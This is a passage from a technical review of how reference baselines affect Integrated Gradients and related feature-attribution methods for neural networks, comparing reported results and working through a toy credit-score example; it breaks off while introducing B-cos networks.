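Tran and colleagues tested the method on correctly classified photographs from the ImageNet and COCO collections, using seven networks. They compared it with a plain average over the same six baselines, which isolates the effect of the weights. They call this average Expected Gradients, although the original method of that name samples the training data. Besides the deletion score, they measured overlap, the extent to which the top-ranked pixels fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object.

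| Method | Mean deletion score (lower is better) | Mean overlap (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.0575 | 0.4071 | 0.60 |
| Weighted IG | 0.0428 | 0.4554 | 3.45 |

Both scores improved on every network, with the deletion score falling by 19 to 36 percent and overlap rising by 6 to 19 percent. The results were similar with α set to 0.3 or 0.7, and the method also beat the plain average on two object detectors. However, it takes about 5.7 times as long to run.

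Leaving out the baselines with the lowest weights hardly changed the results, with a deletion score of 0.0423 and an overlap of 0.4558. The original version of the paper presented this filtering as a way to save computation. The revision corrects that claim, because the method has to compute every map before it can filter any out.

In one experiment, averaging baselines mattered much more than weighting them. Tran and colleagues combined both with IDGI, a variant of IG that reweights the slopes along the path. Replacing IDGI's single baseline with a plain average over several lowered the deletion score from 0.0695 to 0.0526, and weighting them lowered it only a little further, to 0.0501.

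### What the weights depend on

Tran and colleagues also prove that, on average, weighting puts a larger share of the credit on relevant pixels than a plain average does. The proof assumes that, across many pictures, baselines with a better Dα produce maps with more of their credit on relevant pixels. For example, if two maps put 60 and 40 percent of their credit on relevant pixels, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 56 percent, while equal weights give 50 percent.

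The proof therefore depends mostly on this assumption. To check it, Tran and colleagues treated the pixels inside COCO's object outlines as the relevant ones. The share of credit inside the outline generally fell from the fittest baseline to the least fit on all seven networks, with small exceptions on two of them. But the network may have used pixels outside the object. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, many of the relevant pixels lie outside the dog. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the proof does not guarantee the result for any individual picture.

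A more basic problem is that the fitness test, like the deletion score, needs a replacement for masked pixels, so someone has to choose zero or another supposedly neutral value before the method can score the six baselines. The next table shows Weighted IG applied to the toy credit score, where the applicant's output is 1.5. The two baselines are (0, 0), which ranks income first, and (1.5, 0), which ranks tenure first.

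| Value of masked features | α | Dα for (0, 0) | Dα for (1.5, 0) | Score of income | Score of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | None | None | None | None |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

In the first row, masking income lowers the output to 0.5, below the target of 0.75, so the baseline that ranks income first needs only one masked feature and gets two thirds of the weight. In the third row, the output can't fall below 1, so it never reaches the target and the weights are undefined. In the last row, masking tenure alone is enough to reach the target of 1.05, so the weights favour the other baseline and tenure ranks first.

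The fitness test also closely resembles the deletion score that Tran and colleagues use to judge the method, since both mask the top-ranked pixels in the same way and track the same output. With α = 0.5, the fitness is the point at which the deletion curve has fallen to half its starting height, and the deletion score is the area under that curve. If the curve never rises and reaches half its height after a share d of the pixels, the area is between 0.5d and 0.5 + 0.5d of the maximum. Selecting maps with a small d therefore tends to favour those with a good deletion score.

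The improvement in deletion is therefore weak evidence that the weighted maps are more accurate. The overlap result is more independent, but it only measures whether the attribution falls on the object.

Weighting doesn't avoid the theorem of Jia and colleagues either. Since the weights depend on the model, the scores for a sum of two models may not equal the sums of the two models' scores, so the method isn't additive. It also isn't baseline-invariant, because a different set of six baselines can still produce a different ranking.

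### Choosing a baseline for a particular score

BEE, presented by Barkan and colleagues at AAAI 2025, uses a quality score to select a single map instead of weighting several. They found that the best type of baseline depends on the score. The table gives the share of cases in which each type produced the best map for ResNet101.

| Type of baseline | Best for deletion | Best for insertion |
|---|---|---|
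| Uniform noise | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise around the input | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Blurred | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Constant | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Training images | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The training-image baseline averages 100 maps, much as Expected Gradients does, but it rarely performed best. This may be partly because its maps vary less between draws, which makes an exceptionally good result less likely.

The user chooses a quality score for BEE to optimise. BEE learns from 5,000 training pictures which types of baseline tend to score well. For each picture, it estimates every type's chance of success, draws a baseline of the most promising type, scores the resulting attribution map and updates its estimates. The estimates include some randomness, so BEE keeps trying types that have not yet done well. For a new picture, it draws eight baselines from the learned mixture, computes a map from each and keeps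 the map with the best score. A slower version continues learning while it processes the new picture.

On ResNet101, BEE improved IG's deletion score from 13.49% to 11.19%, or to 10.42% in its slower version. It raised the insertion score from 39.87% to 51.15%, or to 51.73% in the slower version. BEE also applies IG to the network's last internal layer instead of the pixels, a change unrelated to baselines. That change alone raised insertion to 47.53%, which is most of the improvement. It left deletion slightly worse, at 13.72%, so the gain in deletion came from BEE's choice of baselines.

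Keeping the best of several maps would improve the score even if no type of baseline were better than another. If the scores were random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of eight would average 0.89 and the best of 64 would average 0.98. Without the extra learning, BEE's deletion score likewise improved from 12.12 with four draws to 11.19 with eight and 8.47 with 64. The methods in the main comparison did not select the best of several maps in this way.

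Barkan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they drew 100 baselines of each type and kept the best map so far for each. BEE quickly approached the results of the best type for each score, while drawing evenly from all five types did much worse. BEE therefore learns which baselines suit a given score.

The user no longer chooses the baseline but still has to choose the quality score. BEE is the clearest case of choosing a baseline after seeing how the candidates perform, since it makes a new selection for every picture. Using eight scores could therefore produce eight different explanations of one prediction. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often want one explanation that does well on several scores, and suggest optimising a combination of them. The user would then have to decide how much weight to give each score.

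## Computing the reference from the model and the input

Weighted IG and BEE use baselines from a list supplied in advance. Other methods compute a context-aware reference, which depends on the input being explained, the model or both. The user doesn't have to supply a baseline, but the computation has its own settings. Related methods keep a simple baseline and change the path from it to the input, or how credit builds up along that path.

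### Searching close to the input

In *UNI*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) object to fixed baselines because each one hides a particular kind of feature, which they showed with artificially altered photographs. With a black baseline, IG missed dark parts such as a boat's hull. With a blurred baseline, it produced poor maps for blurred photographs, and with a noisy baseline, it produced speckled maps for noisy ones.

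UNI builds a separate baseline for each picture, using the trained network, the picture and its class label:

1. Take one training step in reverse, changing the network's weights in the direction that raises its error on this picture fastest. This gives a copy of the network that has partly "unlearned" the picture.
2. Run the copy on the picture and record its class probabilities.
3. Search for a small change to the picture that makes the original network give similar probabilities. The changed picture is the baseline.
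4. Run IG on the original network from this baseline to the picture.

The remaining choices are the size of the reverse step and the length ε of the change to the picture, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The search always rescales the change to this length, and the standard setting is 0.25. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each value in a 224-by-224 colour picture typically changes by about 0.0006, less than a fifth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. A person couldn't see the difference and the object is still in the picture, so "absent" here means only that the network has become less confident.

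Over such a short distance a network is often close to linear, which makes it easier to see what the scores measure. Let gᵢ be the slope of the output with respect to feature i, and let ‖g‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The change of length ε that lowers the output most moves feature i by −εgᵢ/‖g‖. Multiplying the distance back to the input by the slope gives

score of feature i ≈ εgᵢ²/‖g‖

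This simplifies UNI, which matches all the class probabilities instead of lowering one output, but it suggests that UNI ranks features largely by how steeply the output changes near the input. In the toy credit score, the applicant's income of 2 is well above the cap of 1, so the slope with respect to income is zero and a short search would never change income. Income would get an attribution of 0, although it supplied two thirds of the credit score. IG uses a distant baseline partly to avoid this problem.

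Choi and colleagues report that UNI did better than IG on several tests. On a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between progress along the path and the network's confidence was 0.97 for UNI and 0.69 for IG. They also altered photographs slightly to disrupt the explanations. Across six networks, UNI's maps kept 35 to 41 percent of their top 1,000 pixels, compared with 15 to 26 percent for IG. This is a clear improvement, but the test measures robustness to a changed photograph, and most of the top pixels still changed.

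They also argue that completeness requires confidence to rise steadily from the baseline to the input. But completeness holds even if the output rises and falls on the way, because the slopes along any smooth path add up to the difference between the outputs at its two ends. A steady rise does make the sum easier to approximate with few sample points.

Boundary-based IG also uses a nearby reference, which Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, define as the closest input that the model puts in a different class. They start from a linear classifier, where the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary fully describes how the model separates the classes. A deep network's boundary has many pieces, and a path from a distant black image may collect slopes from pieces that have little to do with the prediction, while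 a path from the nearest boundary stays in the relevant region.

Finding the exact nearest point is NP-hard for networks built from linear pieces, so in practice the reference is the nearest point that a search finds. The reference also depends on how the method measures distance. Suppose the lender in the toy example approves applicants who score at least 1.2. The table shows what happens if the lender records job tenure in units a tenth as large and adjusts the model so that every credit score stays the same.

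| Unit of tenure | Applicant | Nearest point on the boundary | Score of income | Score of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.3 |
| A tenth as large | (2, 10) | (0.70, 9.94) | 0.297 | 0.003 |

In the original units, shortening the tenure is the shortest way to reach the boundary. In the smaller units, the same change in tenure covers ten times the distance, so lowering the income is shorter and the ranking reverses. Standardising the features would fix their units, but standardising is also a choice. Pixels share a common scale, so the problem is less severe for images.

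### Defining the reference by its output

Another approach starts with the output that should represent "no information". For a classifier, a natural candidate is an equal probability for every class. This distribution has the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined as

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Tan (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes a baseline on this principle, as a way of making IG's "uninformative" reference precise. Tan also builds the new baseline into an ablation test, which measures the effect of removing features. As with deletion scores, a match between the method's baseline and the test's replacement could favour the method.

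A method that defines its reference by the model's output also needs a rule for choosing among the inputs that produce that output. Suppose a two-class model uses the logistic function to turn x₁ − x₂, the function from the theorem of Jia and colleagues, into a probability. The baselines (−1, −1) and (1, 1) both give each class a probability of one half, the maximum-entropy output, but they lead to opposite feature rankings.

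Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, adopt the maximum-entropy idea and supply such a rule. Their method starts at the image and changes it gradually until the prediction approaches the target:

1. Compute a route of intermediate probability distributions from the model's prediction to equal probabilities.
2. Change the image in small steps so that the model's predictions roughly follow this route.
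3. Add up the slopes of the chosen class's score along the resulting series of images.

The route comes from Fisher–Rao geometry, a standard way of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Taking the square root of every probability places each distribution on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. If θ is the angle between the starting distribution p and the target q, the distribution a fraction α of the way along is

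p(α) = [(sin((1 − α)θ)·√p + sin(αθ)·√q) / sin θ]²

With two classes, the halfway point between the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.72, 0.28), slightly different from the simple average of (0.7, 0.3).

The geometry determines the predictions along the route, but many images can give the same prediction. The images FRInGe uses therefore depend on its step limits, a damping term and two penalties for rough, speckled changes. In one example without these penalties or the geometric correction to each step, the prediction changed substantially while the picture looked almost the same. The penalties produce smoother changes, but they add an assumption about photographs that doesn't come from the model. Martino and Tschiatschek accept that other kinds of data would need different penalties.

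The search can also stop short of its target. The average gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.148 for a ResNet-18 and 2.435 for a ResNet-50, where zero means the final prediction equals the target. Both figures come from runs without the limit on pixel changes, and that limit tends to widen the gap. With 1,000 classes, a prediction spread evenly over 1,000/e^2.435, or about 88, classes would give a divergence of 2.435. The ResNet-50's reference therefore still contained a good deal of information about the class. FRInGe's scores are still complete because they explain the difference between the input and the endpoint the search reached.

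FRInGe did best on magnitude-aligned scoring, which measures whether the sizes of the scores, as well as their order, match the changes in the model's confidence. On the insertion version of this measure, it beat ten other methods on five of six networks. Blur IG did better on ordinary insertion and deletion scores, which use only the order. FRInGe is slow, taking 44 to 319 seconds per image, compared with 2 to 15 for IG. FRInGe-B, a version that needs less computation, compares the chosen class only with all the others combined, and it improved the ordinary insertion and deletion scores on five networks.

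*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed choosing the baseline for Shapley values by neutrality instead of missingness. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the background data. Hentschel argues that the background should depend on the question. To explain why a model gives this output rather than its unconditional prediction, Hentschel proposes a localised version of the observed data as the reference. Using real records avoids invented inputs, but the user must decide how close a record has to be to count.

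### Changing the path

Blur IG starts with a heavily blurred copy of the picture and sharpens it gradually. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, introduced it for images and sound, and present it as eliminating IG's baseline parameter. If L(α) is the picture after a Gaussian blur of strength α, the score of pixel i is

∫ from α_max to 0 of (∂F/∂Lᵢ) × (∂Lᵢ/∂α) dα

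The first factor is the slope of the output with respect to the pixel in the blurred picture, and the second is how fast that pixel changes as the blur weakens. The scores in the resulting map sum to the output for the sharp picture minus the output for the most blurred one. The most blurred picture is therefore still a baseline, although the method derives it from the input.

The argument for blurring is that a path should remove features without creating new ones. A path from a noisy image can introduce spots and edges that aren't in the photograph, and the network may respond to them. Xu and colleagues rely on a mathematical result that the Gaussian blur is the only smoothing of its kind that treats all directions and scales alike and never strengthens a local peak or trough in brightness. This is a good reason to prefer it to other smoothing methods, but it doesn't ensure that the network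 treats the blurred picture as uninformative.

The blur limit α_max takes over the role of the baseline. Xu and colleagues say only that it should be large enough to leave no information, and don't report results for different limits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a maximum blur with a standard deviation of 35 pixels when they ran Blur IG for comparison in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a wave-like pattern with period P by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). At 35 pixels, a pattern that spans a 224-pixel picture once would keep about 62 percent of its contrast. Small objects disappear at this blur, but a bright sky above dark ground doesn't, and a network that uses such a layout could still respond to it.

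Blur IG is also biased towards certain features. Xu and colleagues compare it with IG on an image of a baboon. IG highlights the pink face when the baseline is a greyscale copy of the image, and light areas when the baseline is black. Blur IG highlights the outline of the head and limbs, which they describe as a bias towards shape. Smooth areas change little until the blur is strong, so colour differences inside them are likely to receive less credit.

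One of their examples offers stronger evidence than the appearance of a map. For a container that the network classified as eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the label, while IG and Grad-CAM highlighted the top. The network classified similar containers without a label as water jugs, which suggests that the label mattered.

Larger comparisons are less consistent. In Kim and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with a ResNet18, Blur IG scored better than IG on both insertion (0.350 against 0.256) and deletion (0.038 against 0.097). But Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found that IG did better on a ResNet101 by both kinds of measure, with 0.395 against 0.310 for insertion and 0.388 against 0.430 for deletion. The networks and test settings differ, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Martino and Tschiatschek, whose tests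 also favoured Blur IG, suspect it benefited because those tests remove pixels by blurring.

Spectral IG, Kim and colleagues' own method, keeps an ordinary baseline but changes the order in which the picture appears. It applies singular value decomposition to the difference between an image x and a baseline x′, usually black, in each colour channel. This splits the difference into simple patterns, ranked by how much of it they account for. The path adds the highest-ranked patterns first, so in photographs broad shapes usually appear before fine texture.

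An overlap setting ω controls how much the patterns overlap as they appear along the path. A pattern whose size is a fraction r of the largest one starts to appear at (1 − ω)(1 − r) and is complete after a further distance ω. With the standard ω of 0.4, the largest pattern appears between 0 and 0.4, and a pattern half as large appears between 0.3 and 0.7. When ω is 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is IG's straight line.

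The new path partly solves the black cat problem, because each pattern can brighten or darken a black pixel along the way, even though the patterns cancel out at that pixel by the end. For a picture with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), the black pixel rises to about 0.4 before returning to zero. If the model's slope differs between the way up and the way down, the pixel receives a non-zero score.

Kim and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18. They measured quality with DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. Guided IG, the third method in the table, chooses its path by changing the pixels with the smallest slopes first.

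| Method | Black baseline | Average-colour baseline | Blurred baseline | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.1564 | 0.2720 | 0.3036 | 0.2440 | 0.1471 |
| Guided IG | 0.2540 | 0.3320 | 0.2884 | 0.2915 | 0.0780 |
| Spectral IG | 0.3453 | 0.3247 | 0.3138 | 0.3279 | 0.0316 |

Spectral IG has the highest mean score and the smallest spread between its best and worst scores. Most of IG's spread comes from the black baseline. Without that baseline, the spread is 0.0316 for IG, 0.0436 for Guided IG and 0.0109 for Spectral IG. Spectral IG is still the most stable, but its advantage over IG is much smaller in absolute terms, and Guided IG scores slightly higher than Spectral IG with the average colour baseline.

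The table reports the stability of a quality score, not of the maps, for only one network and three baselines. The new path also cannot guarantee a stable ranking, because the choice of path makes no difference for a linear model. Spectral IG therefore reverses the ranking on x₁ − x₂ just as IG does.

### Changing how each step shares its credit

Myana and colleagues keep the straight path and the black baseline. At each step along the path, the output changes by some amount Δf, and their entropy-regularised IG divides Δf among the features with the weights

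wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is feature i's slope at that point. The temperature τ determines how evenly the method spreads the credit. A low temperature gives nearly everything to the steepest feature, and a high one gives all features almost equal shares. Myana and colleagues derive the formula as the most even set of weights that still gives enough credit to steep features. Their purpose is to prevent a few erratic slopes from dominating the map.

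Unlike IG's formula, this one doesn't multiply by a feature's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel can receive credit with a black baseline. But a feature with no effect also receives credit, because exp(0) is 1. In the toy example with the standard temperature of 3, the baseline (0, 0) gives income 0.82 and tenure 0.68, while (1.5, 0) gives them 0.24 and 0.26. The ranking still reverses, and in the second case income receives almost half the credit although it made no difference to the output anywhere along the path. The method remains complete but loses specificity. As the temperature rises, it approaches the equal-shares method, which satisfies baseline invariance but explains nothing.

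The "stable" in the paper's title refers to stability under small changes to the photograph. Myana and colleagues report that the new method was about 55 times as stable as the next best on ImageNet. Two of their three stability measures use the absolute change in the scores, which is automatically small when a method spreads a fixed total over many pixels. The third divides the change by the size of the map, and by that measure the score on a ResNet101 improved about twelvefold, from 12.5 to 1.07. Myana and colleagues caution that a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. On insertion and deletion measures, their method performed about as well as its strongest competitor.

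They also tested twelve baselines on two networks. For four of the baselines, the table gives the average overlap between the highlighted area and a human-drawn outline of the object.

| Baseline | EVA-02 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| Average colour | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.032 | 0.158 |

Changing the baseline from black to another constant colour changed the overlap only a little on either network. Changing it to Gaussian noise reduced the overlap by three quarters on EVA-02 but hardly affected it on the ResNet101. A method that is stable under small changes to the photograph can therefore still be sensitive to the baseline, and a test on one network may not reveal this sensitivity.

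### The settings that replace the baseline

A claim that a method needs no baseline is more convincing if its authors have varied whatever took the baseline's place.

| Method | Important setting | Standard value | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Reverse step; length of the change | 1; 0.25 | None |
| Blur IG | Strongest blur | Enough to remove information | None |
| FRInGe | Target distribution | Equal probabilities | None |
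| FRInGe | Smoothing and step limits | Tuned for each network | Yes |
| Spectral IG | Baseline | Black | Three baselines |
| Spectral IG | Overlap ω | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Entropy-regularised IG | Baseline | Black | Twelve baselines |
| Entropy-regularised IG | Temperature τ | 3 | 0.001 to 1,000 |

Choi and colleagues varied the number of sample points on UNI's path, using 1, 15 and 30, and the maps looked similar. This tests the accuracy of the sum, not the choice of reference. A longer search could reach a different baseline. In the toy example, a change of 0.25 leaves income above the cap, but a much larger change could bring it below.

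The new settings can affect results as much as the choice of baseline. For Spectral IG on pet photographs, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363, slightly below IG's 0.379. This drop of 0.158 is larger than the spread of 0.147 across the three baselines for IG on ImageNet, although the datasets differ. Kim and colleagues found stable results between 0.3 and 0.5, so the standard value is reasonable for photographs. In a small trial on text, the method approached IG's performance only when ω was large, which suggests that the best value depends on the kind of data.

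Martino and Tschiatschek found that FRInGe was most sensitive to its smoothing penalties and to its limit on how far the pixels can move in one step. They tuned the settings separately for each network, using a combination of insertion, deletion and a third faithfulness measure. The user therefore avoids choosing a baseline only after somebody has chosen a quality score to tune for. The target distribution is easier to discuss because it is an explicit part of the method. A user could replace equal probabilities with a particular rival class, or with a tie between two classes, to ask a different contrastive question. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest such targets but leave them to later work.

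Entropy-regularised IG also needs a compromise. Raising the temperature made the maps steadily less noisy, but their faithfulness and overlap with objects peaked at a temperature of around 3. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine the best temperature, so they chose it by experiment.

### Can a flawed model supply its own reference?

UNI, Boundary-based IG and FRInGe use the model to find the reference and then use that reference to explain the same model. This may be circular, since a flaw in the model could distort the reference that people use to look for flaws.

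Choi and colleagues answer that an explanation should contain only the model's own bias. A black baseline adds a bias against dark pixels that the network never had, whereas UNI is meant to add none. This defence is reasonable for many flaws in a model. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a reference that lowers its confidence by changing the snow will help reveal the mistake.

The defence is weaker when the flaw affects the search itself. Tiny patterns that people can't see often change a network's prediction, and a search for a nearby reference may rely on them. The resulting map would accurately show that the network is fragile, but it might not show which parts of the object normally matter. Martino and Tschiatschek cite this fragility as a reason for FRInGe's smoothing penalties. The penalties add an outside assumption so that the model doesn't determine the reference alone,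 which is the opposite of UNI's approach. Blur IG and Spectral IG largely avoid the problem because neither uses the model to construct its path.

UNI has another weakness, because its first step changes the network's weights. Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, for example if one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved. A reverse training step can change the two networks' outputs differently, which can lead to different baselines and different explanations for identical predictions. Choi and colleagues want UNI to preserve IG's usual properties, but implementation invariance isn't guaranteed if the baseline depends on the weights.

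A reference that is neutral for the model may also be the wrong comparison for the user. A scan that makes a network assign equal probability to every disease does not necessarily look like a scan of a healthy patient, which a doctor may want as the reference. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, seek medically meaningful baselines.

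Choi and colleagues leave to future research how a model's robustness and built-in biases affect its baselines. Their experiments use standard image classifiers without a known, planted flaw. A more direct test would use a network like the one Sturmfels and colleagues trained to rely on the bright corner of a digit, and check whether the computed reference changes that corner and whether the attribution map highlights it.

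## Networks whose structure fixes the reference

Developers can design a network so that its structure determines the reference, whereas UNI, FRInGe and similar methods use a reference found after training. In additive models, the choice of baseline has a limited and predictable effect. Bias-free networks and B-cos networks fix the baseline at zero.

### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up one function per feature, F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), so its features never interact. The toy credit score, min(x₁, 1) + 0.5·x₂, is an example. With baseline b, feature i's attribution is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), from the second section, so changing the baseline shifts that attribution by the same amount for every input.

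Because of this, the baseline doesn't affect comparisons between two inputs. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 0.5 instead of 2.

| Baseline | Score of income 2 | Score of income 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The term gᵢ(bᵢ) appears in both scores, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. A lender therefore doesn't need to choose a baseline to rank applicants by how much their income helped them, but still needs one to compare income with tenure for a single applicant.

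*Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) states that the Shapley values of a GAM are the values of its functions, gᵢ(xᵢ). This is true only if every function is zero at the baseline, and a developer can change where the functions are zero without changing any prediction. For example, subtracting 1 from the income function and adding 1 to the tenure function leaves every credit score the same. But the first applicant's function values change from (1, 0.5) to (0, 1.5), so tenure now ranks above income. The new values are the Shapley values for a baseline of (1, −2), which no applicant could have because job tenure can't be negative.

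A common convention avoids this problem by shifting each function so that it averages zero over the training data. The function values then equal the Shapley values computed with the marginal average as the reference. This gives everyone who uses the model the same reference, but the reference still depends on who is in the training data.

Additive models can be accurate on small tables. In Wang, Wang and Inouye's tests, a GAM classified 59.7 percent of cases correctly on a yeast protein dataset, compared with about 57.5 percent for two ordinary neural networks. On a breast cancer dataset, it scored 96.9 percent, compared with 96.6 and 97.1 percent for the networks. It also did well on a synthetic dataset with 16 features, but the data suited an additive model because the only interaction was the product of all 16 features. Each feature was between −0.5 and 0.5, so the product never exceeded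 0.00002. Additive models are much less suitable for images, where the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours.

Wang, Wang and Inouye therefore propose ShapNets, which allow some interactions. A ShapNet contains many small modules, each of which usually takes two to four features, computes their exact Shapley values and passes those values on. A shallow ShapNet has one layer of modules, and summing their values gives the exact Shapley values of the whole network. Deep ShapNets stack several layers and keep completeness, but their scores are no longer exact Shapley values. On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, a deep ShapNet was 82.1 percent accurate, compared with 80.0 percent for a similar conventional network and 99.7 percent for the best model at the time. ShapNets need about four times as much computation as an ordinary network with a similar number of parameters.

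Each module needs a reference to compute its Shapley values. The reference is zero in every layer after the first, but in the first layer it depends on the application, so the developer has to choose it before training. Changing it later would change the network's predictions as well as its explanations. Nobody can therefore swap the baseline unnoticed, but a user also can't correct a poor one without retraining. The next section covers ViaSHAP, which instead trains a network to produce Shapley values as part of its prediction.

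### Removing the biases

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) shows that removing the bias from every layer gives zero a special role in much more flexible networks. The bias is the constant that a layer adds to its weighted sums. The researchers wanted to make IG fast enough to use during training, rather than robust to the baseline.

Without biases, many networks scale with their input. Suppose we multiply every input value by a positive number α. Each weighted sum in the first layer is then α times as large. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, passes this factor on. So does pooling, which takes the average or the maximum of neighbouring values. The same happens in every later layer, and the result is

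F(αx) = αF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α times the slope at αx on the left and α times the slope at x on the right. The slope with respect to each feature is therefore the same all along the line from zero to the input. IG with a zero baseline averages the slope over exactly this line, so

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is input×gradient, which needs only one gradient calculation. Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that if F(αx) = αᵏF(x), IG equals input×gradient divided by k.

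A single-unit network shows why the biases matter. Let F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 and the slopes are 2 and −1, so input×gradient gives (2, −1). On the line from (0, 0) to the input, both features equal α, so the unit computes ReLU(α − 0.5). It is off for the first half and on for the second, so the average slopes are 1 and −0.5.

| Network | Output at (1, 1) | Input×gradient | IG from zero |
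|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) | 0.5 | (2, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

With the bias, the input×gradient scores sum to 1, twice the output. Without the bias, the unit is active along the whole line, so the two methods agree and their scores sum to the output.

Hesse and colleagues tested the change on three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured accuracy as how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses, and the gap between the two attribution methods as the average difference between their scores, relative to the size of the IG score.

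| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap almost disappeared, as expected from the proof, and the remaining gap comes from approximating IG's integral with a sum. The largest loss of accuracy was 1.44 percentage points, for the ResNet-50, a variant designed to train without normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values inside a network and usually add biases of their own.

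The benefit is speed rather than better explanations. On the bias-free AlexNet, input×gradient and IG with 128 sample points both scored 7.38 on one quality test. IG scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, although scores from different networks aren't strictly comparable.

### When zero is a poor reference

Hesse and colleagues point out that a zero baseline generally gives less credit to features with values close to zero, which can be misleading. Like Ancona and colleagues, they still consider zero reasonable for a network without biases, but note that other baselines may suit some tasks better.

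A bias-free network also can't represent every useful function, though for images it is often an advantage that the output scales with the input. Multiplying a picture by 0.3 lowers its contrast but leaves the network's ranking of the classes unchanged. The bias-free AlexNet kept its accuracy as the contrast fell, while the ordinary one became much less accurate.

For tabular data, the same property can be a serious restriction. In the toy credit score, the applicant with an income of 2 and a tenure of 1 scores 1.5. A bias-free network would have to give someone with half the income and half the tenure half that score, 0.75, but the real formula gives 1.25 because income above 1 adds nothing.

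A developer could get around this by adding a column that always contains 1, which makes the model min(x₁, x₀) + 0.5·x₂, where x₀ is the new column. This function scales with its input, so input×gradient equals IG from zero. For the applicant, the scores are 0 for income, 0.5 for tenure and 1 for the constant column. These scores are complete, but two thirds of the credit goes to a column that contains no information about the applicant. With the same zero baseline, IG on the original formula gave that credit to income.

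Hesse and colleagues also ran an experiment on medical data in which the fixed baseline had a small drawback. They used a US health survey of 13,000 people with 118 features, such as age, sex and vital signs, to predict who would still be alive ten years later. To imitate a shortage of data, they drew 200 random samples of 100 people and trained a small network on each. During training, they penalized attributions that were spread over many features, so the attributions influenced what the network learned.

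Removing the biases had almost no effect on accuracy when the network trained without the penalty. With the penalty, input×gradient on the bias-free network led to better predictions than the other methods that use one gradient per step. Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference records to do equally well, and so about 32 times as many gradient calculations. With more than 32 references it did slightly better, which Hesse and colleagues attribute to the fixed baseline and lack of biases in their own method. They consider this small loss worthwhile because their method needs much less computation. The comparison measured how useful the attributions were for training, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they explain a prediction.

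### B-cos networks

Removing biases makes the scores add up, but the resulting maps can still be noisy and hard to read. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) address this in *B-cos Networks* by also changing what each unit computes. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and then computes

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

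The first factor is the ordinary weighted sum. The second is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction, and shrinks as the angle between them grows. The setting B controls how strongly the unit penalises poor alignment, and B = 1 removes the penalty.

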